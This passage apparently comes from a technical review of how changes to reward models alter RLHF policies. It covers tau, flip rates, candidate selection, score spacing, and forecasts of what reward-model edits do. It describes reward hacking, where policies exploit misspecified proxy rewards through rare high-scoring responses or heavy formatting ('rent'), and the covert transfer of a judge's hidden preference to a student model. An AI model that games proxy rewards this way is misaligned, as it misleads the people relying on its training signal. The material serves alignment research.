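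A high flip rate may also have little effect on how much people like the resulting policy. The preferred examples in Frick and colleagues' training data were the top responses out of 16. With sets of that size, models with different pretraining seeds in the older experiment disagreed on the top response 60% of the time. If the nine reward models disagreed about as often, replacing one with another changed the preferred example for most prompts. Yet the best and worst of the nine policies were only 44 points apart on Chatbot Arena's scale, which means that people would prefer the better one in about 56% of comparisons. The policies may still behave differently, because two policies can win equally often with quite different responses.

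## Rare high-scoring responses: how the choice of candidates changes the result

The reward models that differed only in their seed disagreed slightly about most responses, so their flip rate rose steadily with the number of candidates. Two rewards can also agree on nearly everything a policy generates and disagree only about a response it rarely produces. Tau and the flip rate reflect that disagreement only if the rare response is among the candidates.

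### One response in fifty

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example of this. A policy can produce three responses to a prompt. Each has an acceptability (the probability that it meets the user's needs) and a spurious score for a feature that the preference data happened to reward. The misspecified reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times the spurious score.

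| Response | Share of samples | Acceptability | Spurious score | Misspecified reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

In this example, acceptability is the old reward and the misspecified reward is the new one. From highest to lowest reward, the old order is 1, 2, 3 and the new order is 3, 1, 2. One pair is concordant and two are discordant, so tau is −1/3, and the top response flips from 1 to 3. If the candidate set contains only responses 1 and 2, tau is 1 and the top response doesn't change.

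Response 3 appears among n samples with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ, and the table below follows from this. Identical samples count as one response when computing tau, and the average tau leaves out the 12% of four-sample sets that contain only one distinct response. The last two columns give the average acceptability of the response that best-of-n returns.

| Samples | Response 3 appears (flip rate) | Mean tau | Best-of-n with old reward | Best-of-n with new reward |
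|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

Every row compares the same two rewards. A developer who tests with 4 samples would find a mild change, while one who tests with 64 would find that the new reward usually picks a different response.

A single sample has an average acceptability of 0.743. Best-of-4 with the new reward improves on that, but best-of-64 does much worse. The normal model from the previous section doesn't apply here, because the two rewards agree on the common responses and disagree about the one the new reward scores highest. Flip cost doesn't reveal the problem either, because a flip from response 1 to response 3 has a flip cost of only 0.02 on the new reward but lowers acceptability by 0.5.

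Reinforcement learning gives the same pattern. With a KL penalty of weight λ, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. At λ = 0.05, response 3 has a probability of only 5%, and average acceptability rises to 0.86. At λ = 0.005, response 3 has a probability of 69%, and average acceptability is 0.55. As λ approaches 0, the probability of response 3 approaches 100% and average acceptability approaches 0.4.

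Eisenstein and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in practice. They trained summarisation policies against their smallest reward models (220 million parameters) and scored the results with a much larger one. Weakening the penalty from λ = 0.5 to 0.1 raised the average score from −0.97 to −0.40, but at λ = 0.01 the score fell to −1.78. Best-of-64 with reward models of the same small size scored −0.24. The weakly penalised policy probably produced summaries that 64 samples from the starting policy rarely include. With reward models of 3 billion parameters, the score kept rising as λ fell to 0.01, so stronger optimisation doesn't always lower the score. But the scoring model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller models and may share some of their errors.

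### What agreement on sampled responses leaves open

In Gans's example, the correlation between the old and new rewards is 0.88 if each response counts in proportion to how often the policy produces it, but exactly 0 if the three responses count equally.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studies how much protection the first kind of correlation offers. It starts from a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, who call a proxy reward "r-correlated" with the true reward if the two have a Pearson correlation of r over the behaviour of a reference policy. A response that the reference policy never produces doesn't affect r, whatever score either reward gives it. If the policy in the example never produced response 3, r would be a perfect 1, because two points always lie on a straight line, and it would stay 1 however differently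 the two rewards scored response 3.

For responses that the reference policy can produce, the correlation does limit the damage. Liu and colleagues prove that switching from the reference policy to another policy that stays within its range changes the average true reward by at least

r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

This change is in standard deviations of the true reward under the reference policy. P is the new policy's average proxy reward, after rescaling the proxy reward to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy is from the reference. For a policy that always returns one response, it is 1/p − 1, where p is that response's probability under the reference policy.

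A policy that always returns response 3 has a P of 1.25 and a χ² of 1/0.02 − 1 = 49. With r = 0.88, the formula allows a loss of up to 2.19 standard deviations, or 0.343 in acceptability. The actual loss, from 0.743 to 0.4, is also 0.343, so this example reaches the worst case the theorem allows.

The guarantee weakens as the response gets rarer. With the same r and P but a response probability of 1 in 10,000, the formula allows a loss of about 47 standard deviations, so it gives no protection in practice. Tau has the same weakness when a developer computes it on sampled responses. In the example, 92% of sampled pairs of different responses keep their order, because most of those pairs consist of responses 1 and 2.

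Trained policies sometimes take actions that the reference policy doesn't cover. Liu and colleagues ran experiments in five environments, including traffic control, glucose monitoring and training a language model. Some policies trained with an earlier method took such actions, even though that method penalises distance from the reference policy. The method estimates this distance with a neural network, and training that network for longer greatly reduced the problem. They found no such actions in two environments, but caution that the network may have missed rare ones.

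They also report how much of each policy's behaviour lies outside the reference policy's range, and exclude that behaviour from the worst-case score. A developer can similarly report what share of a newly trained policy's responses resembles none of the candidates used for tau and the flip rate. For rewards on sequences of actions, the equivalent of choosing candidates is choosing a coverage distribution.

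### Choosing the candidates

A flip rate should be reported with the number of candidates per scenario, the policy that generated them, and its sampling settings. If the deployed system uses best-of-16, the test should use 16 samples from the same policy. A developer who has scored 64 responses per prompt can also compute the flip rate on random subsets of 4 and 16 to see how quickly it rises with the number of candidates.

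The measured effect of the number of candidates also depends on which coefficient is used. Average Spearman correlation tends to rise with the number of candidates even when agreement between the rewards is constant. In the normal model, with expected tau fixed at 0.56, average Spearman correlation is 0.56 for 2 responses, 0.64 for 4, 0.72 for 16 and 0.75 for 64. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) compares reward models' rankings of solutions before and after changes to the input, such as removing the question. Spearman correlation rose with the number of candidates, which the paper interprets as more consistent ranking, but the larger sets could explain some of the rise.

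Matching the selection pressure of reinforcement learning is harder. Eisenstein and colleagues cite a bound on how far best-of-n can move from the starting policy:

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence between best-of-n and the starting policy is at most 0.6 for 4 samples, 1.8 for 16 and 3.2 for 64. If training moves a policy to a KL divergence of 10, best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to move as far. Even then, the two methods could favour different responses, because KL measures only the distance from the starting policy.

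Sampling is also an inefficient way to find rare responses. It takes about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of including a response with probability p. That is 150 samples for a response with probability 2% and 30,000 for one with probability 0.01%. Testing on many prompts helps if the same weakness affects most of them. With 500 prompts like the one in Gans's example and 4 samples each, about 39 of the 500 sets would contain the low-quality response that the new reward favours.

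For rarer weaknesses, the developer should search for high-scoring responses directly. They can run best-of-n with a very large n on the new reward, or train a policy against it with a weak KL penalty and add some of its outputs to each scenario. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, for example, policies trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and those trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short.

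The search should also include responses that score highly under the old reward. Suppose a developer replaces the misspecified reward in the example with acceptability. If the candidates don't include response 3, tau is 1 and the flip rate is 0, so the repair appears to have had no effect.

Results that include these added responses belong in a separate row. Their flip rate depends on how hard the developer searched for such responses, so it serves as a stress test and doesn't estimate behavior in deployment.

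The source of ordinary samples may matter less than expected. Wen and colleagues measured reward-model accuracy on responses from four language models, then checked how well each result predicted the outcome of optimising Llama-3-8B. For best-of-n, accuracy on Llama's own responses had a Spearman correlation of 0.64 with the outcome, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for the other three models' responses. For PPO, the correlation was highest for Llama's own responses, at 0.65 compared with 0.53 to 0.60. They conclude that sampling from the model to be optimised may be unnecessary. However, none of the responses came from a policy already optimised against a reward, so the experiment doesn't test whether a candidate set includes rare high-scoring responses.

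### Near-duplicates of the best response

The choice of candidates can also exaggerate a change. Suppose 16 candidates include four nearly identical versions of the best answer, and a new reward shuffles those four at random but leaves the rest in place. The flip rate is 75%, although the user would get nearly the same answer every time. Mean tau is 0.95 because the shuffle affects only 6 of the 120 pairs.

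Landesberg points out that best-of-n is less useful when the candidates are nearly identical, and gives an example with four responses of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A flip among the last three changes quality by at most 0.02, while a flip away from the first lowers it by at least 0.20. Reliably separating trivial flips from serious ones requires comparing the responses themselves, because a flip between two near-copies might have as high a flip cost on the new reward as the flip to response 3 in Gans's example.

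Near-duplicates can hide changes too. If the new reward swaps Y and Z in a set of three different answers, X, Y and Z, tau is 1/3. If ten near-copies replace X and no other pair changes order, only one of 66 pairs is discordant, and tau is 0.97.

Voting theory calls a voting rule "independent of clones" if adding a duplicate of a candidate doesn't change the winner. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) extends this idea to reward models. It defines approximate clones as responses that are close under some distance measure and that every annotator values about equally. For text, this could be the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A training method is robust to approximate clones if adding a sufficiently close copy barely changes any of the learned rewards.

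The standard way of fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model, with a penalty on large rewards, can provably change how it ranks responses when a copy of one is added. It ranks responses by their average win rate against the other responses in the data, so each copy counts as another opponent. Suppose annotators prefer B to A 60% of the time, A to C 80% of the time and B to C 65% of the time. B ranks first, with an average win rate of 62.5% to A's 60%. Adding a copy of C raises A's average to 66.7% and B's to 63.3%, so A ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

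Procaccia and colleagues tested this with descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini, which also simulated three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original data gave its highest average reward to descriptions focused on romance. After the researchers added near-copies to the data, descriptions focused on art had the highest average reward. The experiment used only one prompt and simulated annotators, and the researchers caution that it doesn't show how common near-copies are in real data.

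The proposed remedy gives each response a weight equal to the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. A near-copy then mostly divides the original's weight instead of adding to it. In one example, the response space is a square and a response in one corner has a weight of 0.375. Adding a close copy raises the combined weight to 0.42. In the Paris experiment, this weighting kept the average reward for each topic roughly the same with and without the copies.

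### Grouping equivalent responses before counting

Procaccia and colleagues also suggest clustering similar responses into "meta-alternatives" in training data, where each response often appears in only one comparison. Clustering also works for measuring a reward change. The developer sorts each scenario's candidates into groups of equivalent responses, then counts a flip only if the old and new winners belong to different groups. In the example with four versions of the best answer, this lowers the flip rate from 75% to 0%.

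The rule for grouping responses should not use either reward. Two quite different responses can have almost the same score, so grouping by score would remove some of the flips the developer wants to find. The developer can group responses to mathematics problems by final answer, and programs by their output on a set of tests. Grouping open-ended text requires a judgement of meaning or a threshold on embedding distance, and the developer should set any such threshold before looking at the flips.

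Embedding distance can miss small differences that matter. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" are close as text, but one may be dangerous. Procaccia and colleagues assume in their proof that annotators' values change only gradually with distance, which is false here. A simple check is to read a sample of the flips that grouping removes. As with tie thresholds, a chain of close pairs can link two responses that are far apart. Comparing every response in a group with one central member prevents this.

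Computing tau between groups requires a single score for each group, and the mean of its members is safer than the maximum. If scores contain independent noise with standard deviation s, the highest of 30 equally good copies is on average 2.0s above their true score, compared with 1.0s for the highest of 4. The maximum would therefore favour answers that the policy repeats often. The flip rate should still be based on the individual response that the deployed selector would return.

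Grouping also changes what tau measures, from agreement on the responses a policy typically writes to agreement across the range of different answers it can give. In Gans's example, a set of 64 samples contains about 31 copies each of responses 1 and 2 and one or two of response 3. Without grouping, the expected share of pairs that reverse doesn't depend on the number of samples. Grouping gives response 3 the same weight as the others as soon as it appears, so the mean tau in the earlier table falls from 0.87 to 0.03.

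Reporting the flip rate before and after grouping shows how many flips were between near-copies. If grouping lowers the rate from 30% to 8%, the new winner was a near-copy of the old one in 22% of scenarios. The noise floor needs the same grouping, because repeated runs of one reward also tend to swap near-copies.

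## Same order, different spacing: what the measures miss in training

Tau and the flip rate depend only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on the distances between them. Two rewards can rank every response identically and still produce different policies. Conversely, a flip between two nearly equal scores changes which response best-of-n selects but may barely change a trained policy.

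### What each procedure takes from the scores

Best-of-n uses the scores only to find the top response, so it returns the same response whether the lead is 0.01 or 100. The flip rate therefore gives the fraction of its outputs that change on the tested candidate sets.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* measures a reward model's error by how often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two sampled responses is better. Without ties, this error is (1 − tau)/2 on average. If the error is small and n is well chosen, best-of-n achieves a near-optimal win rate against random responses from the starting policy. A small error doesn't guarantee a near-optimal average reward, because the average also depends on the spacing between rewards.

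Training with a KL penalty uses the gaps between scores, because the best policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward/λ) before rescaling. Many papers write β instead of λ. For two responses A and B with rewards r_A and r_B, this means that

ln(trained odds of A against B) = ln(starting odds of A against B) + (r_A − r_B)/λ

A gap equal to λ multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a gap of 10λ multiplies them by about 22,000. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) points out that this only reweights responses that the starting policy can already produce. A response with a starting probability of zero stays at zero however high its score.

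Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to one prompt and converts each score into an advantage. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula as

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Adding a constant to every score in a group, or doubling them all, leaves the advantages unchanged. Doubling the scores therefore doesn't weaken GRPO's KL penalty, although it does when training uses the raw scores.

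The relative sizes of the gaps within a group still matter, but GRPO limits their effect. If the standard deviation is calculated with a divisor of n, no advantage in a group of n responses can exceed √(n − 1). A response reaches that limit when it scores higher than all the others and the others are tied.

### Two examples with three responses

Suppose responses A, B and C have equal starting probabilities and λ is 1. In the first example, the new reward raises A's score from 2 to 20. In the second, it swaps the scores of A and B, which differ by 0.01. The last two columns list values for A, B and C in that order.

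| | Scores of A, B, C | Probabilities after KL-penalised training | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, old reward | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| Example 1, new reward | 20, 1, 0 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.41, −0.65, −0.76 |
| Example 2, old reward | 1.01, 1.00, 0 | 0.425, 0.421, 0.155 | 0.72, 0.70, −1.41 |
| Example 2, new reward | 1.00, 1.01, 0 | 0.421, 0.425, 0.155 | 0.70, 0.72, −1.41 |

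In the first example, tau is 1 and the argmax does not flip. Yet A's probability rises from 0.67 to almost 1, and the combined probability of B and C falls from 0.33 to less than one in 100 million. Under GRPO, B's advantage falls from 0 to −0.65, so training now discourages B almost as strongly as C. If the standard deviation is calculated with n − 1 instead of n, B's advantage falls to −0.53.

In the second example, tau is 1/3 and the top response flips, so best-of-n would return B instead of A. But the trained probabilities of A and B change by only about 0.004, and their advantages by 0.02. A test set made entirely of such scenarios would have a flip rate of 100%, even though the reward change would have almost no effect on either kind of training.

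The results for KL-penalised training depend on λ. The table gives A's trained probability under the old and new rewards.

| λ | Example 1: A's score rises to 20 | Example 2: A and B swap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 → 0.78 | 0.344 → 0.344 |
| 1 | 0.67 → 1.00 | 0.425 → 0.421 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.52 → 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.73 → 0.27 |

The flip rate is a better guide to the best policy when the penalty is weak compared with the typical score gap. With a very weak penalty, the best policy almost always returns the top response, so a flip changes the policy much more than a larger lead does. With a stronger penalty, the policy depends on the size of the lead, and a flip between responses with nearly equal scores has little effect.

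In GRPO, the effect of a small swap depends on the other scores in the group. If the scores are 1.01, 1.00 and 0.99, the advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22, the same as for 2, 1 and 0. Swapping the top two scores changes both their advantages by 1.22, about sixty times as much as in the second example, although the two scores still differ by only 0.01. A noisy judge can therefore have a large effect on GRPO when the responses in a group are close in quality.

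### What an unchanged order still guarantees

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that if a reward ranks all responses in the same order as the true reward, the best policy for that reward under a KL penalty has a higher average true reward than the starting policy. The proof assumes that the starting policy can produce every response and that the true reward differs between at least two of them. The policy improves because exp(reward/λ) increases with the reward, which moves probability from worse responses to better ones.

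The size of the improvement can vary widely even when tau between the rewards is 1, as it is for any two of the three rewards compared here. In the first example, treat the old scores of 2, 1 and 0 as the true reward, which averages 1 under the starting policy. Training on those scores with λ = 1 raises the average to 1.58. Training on 20, 1 and 0 raises it to 2.00, but moves the policy about four times as far, measured by KL divergence. Training on 0.02, 0.01 and 0 raises it only to 1.007.

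The guarantee also requires the same order for every response the policy can produce, which a tau of 1 on sampled candidates can't establish.

Changing the penalty can also have the same effect as changing the spacing of the rewards. KL divergence depends on which policy comes first, and some methods use KL(starting policy ‖ policy) instead of the usual KL(policy ‖ starting policy). *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that this switch has the same effect on the best policy as keeping the usual penalty and applying a particular strictly increasing function to the reward. For scores of 2, 1 and 0 with λ = 1, the switch raises C's probability from 0.09 to 0.13 and lowers A's from 0.67 to 0.65. The equivalent change in reward would have a tau of 1 and no flips.

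A developer can also remove the original spacing. *InfAlign* (2024) calibrates a reward so that the scores of the starting policy's responses are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. It proves that any strictly increasing transformation of the original reward leaves the calibrated scores unchanged. In the first example, with both rewards, calibration would put the three responses one third apart and A's trained probability would be 0.45.

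Two calibrated rewards that put all responses in the same order therefore have the same best policy. But calibration discards information about how much better one response is than another. Two responses with close original scores end up far apart if many of the starting policy's responses score between them.

### A reward with the right order that trains slowly

The calculations above give the best possible policy, but training often stops before reaching it. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how spacing affects the speed of training. They trained the language model Pythia-2.8B against six reward models, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Five of the six learned from different mixtures of preference data. The researchers made the sixth by compressing the true reward, which kept its ranking but moved the responses'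 scores closer together.

They measured separation by reward variance, which is the variance of a reward's scores across the policy's responses to the same prompt. They first put all the rewards on the same scale, so the differences in the table don't come from one reward having a larger scale than another.

| Reward | Reward variance | Pairs of the policy's responses in the true order |
|---|---|---|
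| Five learned reward models | 0.314 to 0.630 | 59% to 66% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |

Tau between the true reward and its compressed version is 1, and the flip rate is 0. But training on the compressed version raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on a learned model worked better than training on the true reward. Across the six reward models, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, while accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28. With only six models, one of them built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, these correlations don't show how accuracy and training speed are usually related.

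Razin and colleagues also prove that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least a constant times the reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth of its value therefore raises this minimum tenfold. The same reward can separate one policy's responses well and another's poorly, so the relevant variance is the one across responses from the policy the developer plans to train.

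The ranking becomes more important as training continues. With less accurate reward models, the true reward stopped rising sooner, and Razin and colleagues caution that it can eventually fall. For best-of-n, they prove that a reward with perfect accuracy is always optimal. The compressed reward would therefore be as good as the original for best-of-n, even though training with it is slower.

This experiment used RLOO, which subtracts the average of the other responses' scores from each score but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel any compression that shrinks all the gaps in a group by the same factor, so training with GRPO may slow down less.

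### Replacing a judge's scores with their ranks

Kim and Choi tested spacing directly in GRPO while studying whether a judge's hidden preference can pass to a model that trains on its scores. In their experiments, a small student model writes lists of invented words or numbers. The judge is the student's own base model, with a system prompt or additional training that makes it prefer one animal. It scores each list by the log-probability it assigns to the text. The lists must not contain the animal's name.

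Each student has a twin with the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that prefers a different animal. After 80 training steps, Kim and Choi compare how much each student's preference between the two animals has changed. Transfer is half the difference between the twins' changes, measured in log-probability. A transfer of 0.073 means that the twins' odds of naming the first animal rather than the second differ by a factor of about 1.16. They found clear transfer in 18 of 46 settings.

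They ran the rank test in two settings, both with Llama-3.2-1B as the student and sloth and lemur as the animals. Each setting used eight pairs of students. For every group of eight responses, they replaced the judge's scores with fixed values from −3.5 to 3.5, keeping the responses in the same order. By construction, tau between the original and replacement scores is 1 and the flip rate is 0. If the fixed values are evenly spaced, every group has the same eight advantages, ranging from −1.53 to 1.53.

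A control experiment kept the spacing but removed the effect of the judge's animal. Both students in a pair trained on the average of the two judges' scores, so the judges' preferences could no longer make the students differ.

| Reward | Transfer, invented words and fine-tuned judge | Transfer, numbers and prompted judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.073 | 0.089 |
| Fixed rank values | 0.060 | 0.095 |
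| Average of the two judges' scores | −0.034 | 0.004 |

With rank values, the transfer was 82% of its original size in the first setting and 107% in the second. Neither change was statistically detectable (p = 0.73 and 0.78). In both settings, all eight pairs moved in the direction of their judges' preferences. Averaging the judges' scores removed the transfer, although the policies moved about as far from their starting points as before.

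Another control, the reverse of the rank test, randomly reassigned the scores within each group. This kept the eight values and their spacing but discarded their order. The policy then barely changed, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of 0.001 instead of 1.13.

Together, these results are good evidence that order alone can transmit the preference, but they are less informative about how much of the transfer depends on spacing. Treating the p-values as t-test results gives rough 95% intervals for the change in transfer of −0.10 to 0.07 in the first setting and −0.04 to 0.05 in the second. Even the second interval allows a loss of almost half the transfer. Kim and Choi conclude that the order transmits the trait, but they also say in their discussion that the trait acts on the spacing that GRPO preserves. The rank test doesn't support that claim about spacing.

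The test also captures little about the rest of the policy. Both students in a pair received rank values, so any effect of spacing that they shared cancels out of the transfer measure. In the invented-words setting, the policy moved less far from its starting point with rank values than with the original scores (a KL divergence of 0.75 compared with 1.13), although the two rewards had the same order and the measured preference transferred about as strongly.

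It is unclear how far the result extends to ordinary reward changes. The rank test used one model with about a billion parameters, short training runs and a reward based on the probability of meaningless text. The preference accounted for only a few per cent of that reward's variance. A change that penalizes a factual error ten times as heavily as a spelling mistake could alter the spacing more systematically. The test also tried only one alternative spacing, so it doesn't cover a reward that gives one response an extreme score.

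### Measuring a change in spacing

If a reward change leaves the order of responses the same, best-of-n makes the same choices on the tested candidate sets, but training can still produce a different policy, even if the order is also the same for all other responses. A developer who plans to train on the new reward should therefore also measure how the spacing between rewards changed.

For GRPO, the developer can compute every response's advantage under the old and new rewards and average the absolute changes. This average is 0.43 in the first example and 0.01 in the second, which matches the effect on training better than tau or the flip rate does. The groups should have the same size as in training, because the mean and standard deviation depend on which responses are in the group.

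For training on raw scores with a KL penalty, the developer can weight each candidate by exp(reward/λ) under each reward and rescale each set of weights to sum to 1. Candidates sampled from the starting policy already appear in proportion to their starting probabilities, so the weights don't need to include those probabilities. Half the sum of the absolute changes in weight is the share of probability that moves between candidates, which is 0.33 in the first example and 0.004 in the second. This estimate uses the λ planned for training, and the developer should repeat it for any other value under consideration.

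Both calculations use scores the developer already has, but describe only the sampled candidates. The GRPO figure applies to the first training step, before the policy starts producing different responses. The KL figure describes the best policy and can miss a rare response with a very high score. Both figures need a noise floor, especially the GRPO figure.

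## Edited reward models followed through training

The changes in advantages and weights described above measure how strongly a reward change alters training, but they do not predict which behaviour will change. For example, a developer who lowers the reward for headers and bullet points wants to know whether the trained policy will use fewer of them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested a way to predict this. They edited reward models in known ways and fixed a forecast for each edit before training policies on the edited models.

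The experiment builds on work by Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) and uses the same small policy. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, they trained the policy against a small reward model, the proxy, and scored its responses with the average of two larger reward models, the gold reward. The gold reward agreed with judges from another model family on about 86% of response pairs. "Rent" is the standardised proxy reward minus the standardised gold reward. After 600 training steps, 41% of the policy's gain in proxy reward was rent, and formatting accounted for 35% of the increase in rent.

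### The edits and the placebo

The policy is a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with RLOO and a KL penalty of λ = 0.005. The edits concern four features: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of external resources. Before the edits, responses averaged about 16 headers or bold spans and 15 list markers.

Wang and colleagues define a feature's price as the average drop in a response's score when a program deletes the feature and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. To change a price, they retrained the proxy on its original 3,000 preference pairs and about 3,000 new ones. Most of the new pairs are a response and a copy with one feature deleted. If the proxy scored the full response d points above the copy, the unedited training label was σ(d), the Bradley-Terry probability that the full response is better. To raise a feature's price by 4 points, they changed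 the labels on that feature's pairs to σ(d + 4). For example, if d = 0.5, the label rises from 62% to 99%.

Retraining can also change a reward model in unintended ways, so the experiment includes a control, called the placebo. This is a reward model trained on the same pairs, in the same order and with the same seed, but with every label left at σ(d). Unless stated otherwise, the results below compare two policies trained from the same starting point, one on an edited model and the other on the placebo.

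Testing a higher and a lower reward for four features in every combination would take 16 reward models. The experiment uses a fractional factorial design with only eight, those in which an even number of features have the higher reward. Each feature has its higher reward in four models and its lower reward in the other four, so comparing the two groups isolates its effect. But the design can't distinguish some joint effects from each other. For example, the joint effect of headers and list markers looks the same as that of summaries and resource lists.

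The reward for headers and bold text changed less than planned. A planned change of 4 points is about 1.9 standard deviations of the proxy's scores, but the reward moved by only 0.45 to 0.87 on the starting policies' responses. Wang and colleagues therefore based their forecasts on the edited models' actual scores.

The researchers trained six starting policies separately on the placebo and each of the eight edited reward models, giving 54 runs of 200 steps. Before these runs, they sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every starting policy, scored them with all nine reward models and fixed their forecasts. They also fixed an analysis plan, recorded later changes to it and labelled the analyses they added afterwards as exploratory.

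Two of the eight edits raised the reward for summaries and lowered the reward for headers. Responses became so long that 48% of them hit the length limit under one edit and 30% under the other. A rule in the analysis plan excluded these two edits, so the main results cover the other six.

### Deriving the forecast from one update

Let f be the number of headers in a response and r its reward. A small policy update multiplies each response's probability by exp(ηA), where A is the response's reward minus the average reward for that prompt, and η is a small step size. For small η, exp(ηA) is approximately 1 + ηA. Since A averages 0, the probabilities still sum to 1, and the average number of headers changes by about

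η × average of (f × A) = η × Cov(f, r)

The covariance, Cov, is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. Here it is positive if responses with more headers tend to get higher rewards.

The same update has a different effect under each reward, and the difference is

η × Cov(f, r_new) − η × Cov(f, r_old) = η × Cov(f, r_new − r_old)

The predictor is the covariance on the right, which requires only responses from the current policy, a count of the feature in each, and the scores from both rewards. Wang and colleagues compute it within each prompt and then average over prompts, so it doesn't change if the new reward adds the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt.

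For longer training, a coefficient κ replaces η and measures how far the policy moves in the predicted direction. Early in training, κ should be roughly η times the number of steps. If training reached the best policy under the KL penalty, κ would be 1/λ for a small reward change.

A formula derived from one idealised update can predict real training poorly. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tests a similar formula, which predicts how the randomness of a policy's output changes from the covariance between log-probabilities and advantages. The predicted and observed changes were only weakly correlated, which the paper suggests is because the derivation assumes a simpler optimiser than the one used in practice.

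### Headers, tau and flips in one example

The covariance can change while tau and the flip rate stay the same. Suppose a policy is equally likely to give four responses to a prompt, with 0, 2, 4 and 6 headers and old rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. An edit adds 0.1 per header, so the new rewards are 3, 2.2, 1.4 and 0.6. The order is unchanged, so tau is 1 and the preferred response does not flip.

The edit changes the reward by 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the covariance of these changes with the number of headers is 0.5. This increases the incentive to use headers, raising the covariance between headers and reward from −2.5 to −2.0, but responses with fewer headers still score higher. Training therefore removes headers under both rewards, but more slowly under the new one. With η = 0.1, one update lowers the average number of headers from 3 to 2.75 under the old reward and to 2.80 under the new one.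 The difference of 0.05 is η times the covariance of 0.5.

The table compares this edit with three others.

| Edit | New rewards | Tau | Flip? | Covariance of headers with reward change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.1 per header | 3, 2.2, 1.4, 0.6 | 1 | no | 0.5 |
| Add 0.4 per header | 3, 2.8, 2.6, 2.4 | 1 | no | 2.0 |
| Add 0.6 per header | 3, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 | −1 | yes | 3.0 |
| Add 0.6 to the middle two, subtract 0.6 from the others | 2.4, 2.6, 1.6, −0.6 | 2/3 | yes | 0 |

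The covariance grows in proportion to the bonus per header. Tau is 1 while the bonus is below 0.5 and −1 once it is above 0.5; at exactly 0.5, all four responses tie. In the last row, the top response changes but the covariance is 0, so a small update leaves the average number of headers almost the same as under the old reward.

The effect of an edit also depends on the training method. In the first two rows, the new reward is a rescaled and shifted version of the old one, so GRPO's advantages don't change, as a tau of 1 would suggest. With RLOO, both edits weaken the push against headers, even though tau is 1.

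This comparison with tau and the flip rate is an inference from the formula, since Wang and colleagues report neither measure for the old and new rewards. Their τ is a time constant, and their Spearman correlations compare rankings of edits, not of responses. Their edits may have reordered many responses, so the training results don't show how a policy changes when tau is exactly 1.

### How well the forecasts matched the trained policies

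Six edits and four features gave 24 forecasts of whether a feature would become more or less common. Twenty of them had the same direction for all six starting policies. Of those 20, 18 were correct over steps 20 to 30, and all 20 were correct over steps 160 to 200.

Wang and colleagues compared the forecast and observed sizes of the changes in headers and bold text, list markers, and response length. The covariance explained 82% of the standardised change, with a 95% interval of 80% to 88%. This percentage is 1 minus the ratio of squared forecast error to squared observed change, so a forecast of no change would score 0%. They fitted κ to the same runs, separately for each feature, so the 82% is not a fully independent test of the forecast sizes. A single κ for all three features also gave 82%.

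They compared this with a forecast that multiplies the measured changes in each feature's reward by the covariances between features, because a higher reward for headers should also encourage features that tend to appear with them. This forecast also got all 20 directions right, so the two methods differ only in the sizes they predict.

| Share of change explained, steps 160–200 | Covariance | Prices |
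|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold text | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three together | 82% | 50% |

Prices did better for headers, so the covariance's overall advantage comes mainly from length. Length has no price of its own because a program can't remove it without changing the words, as it can with headers. A reward model trained to score headers higher may also give higher scores to longer responses, since they usually contain headers. The difference between the two rewards' scores includes this side effect, but the list of price changes doesn't.

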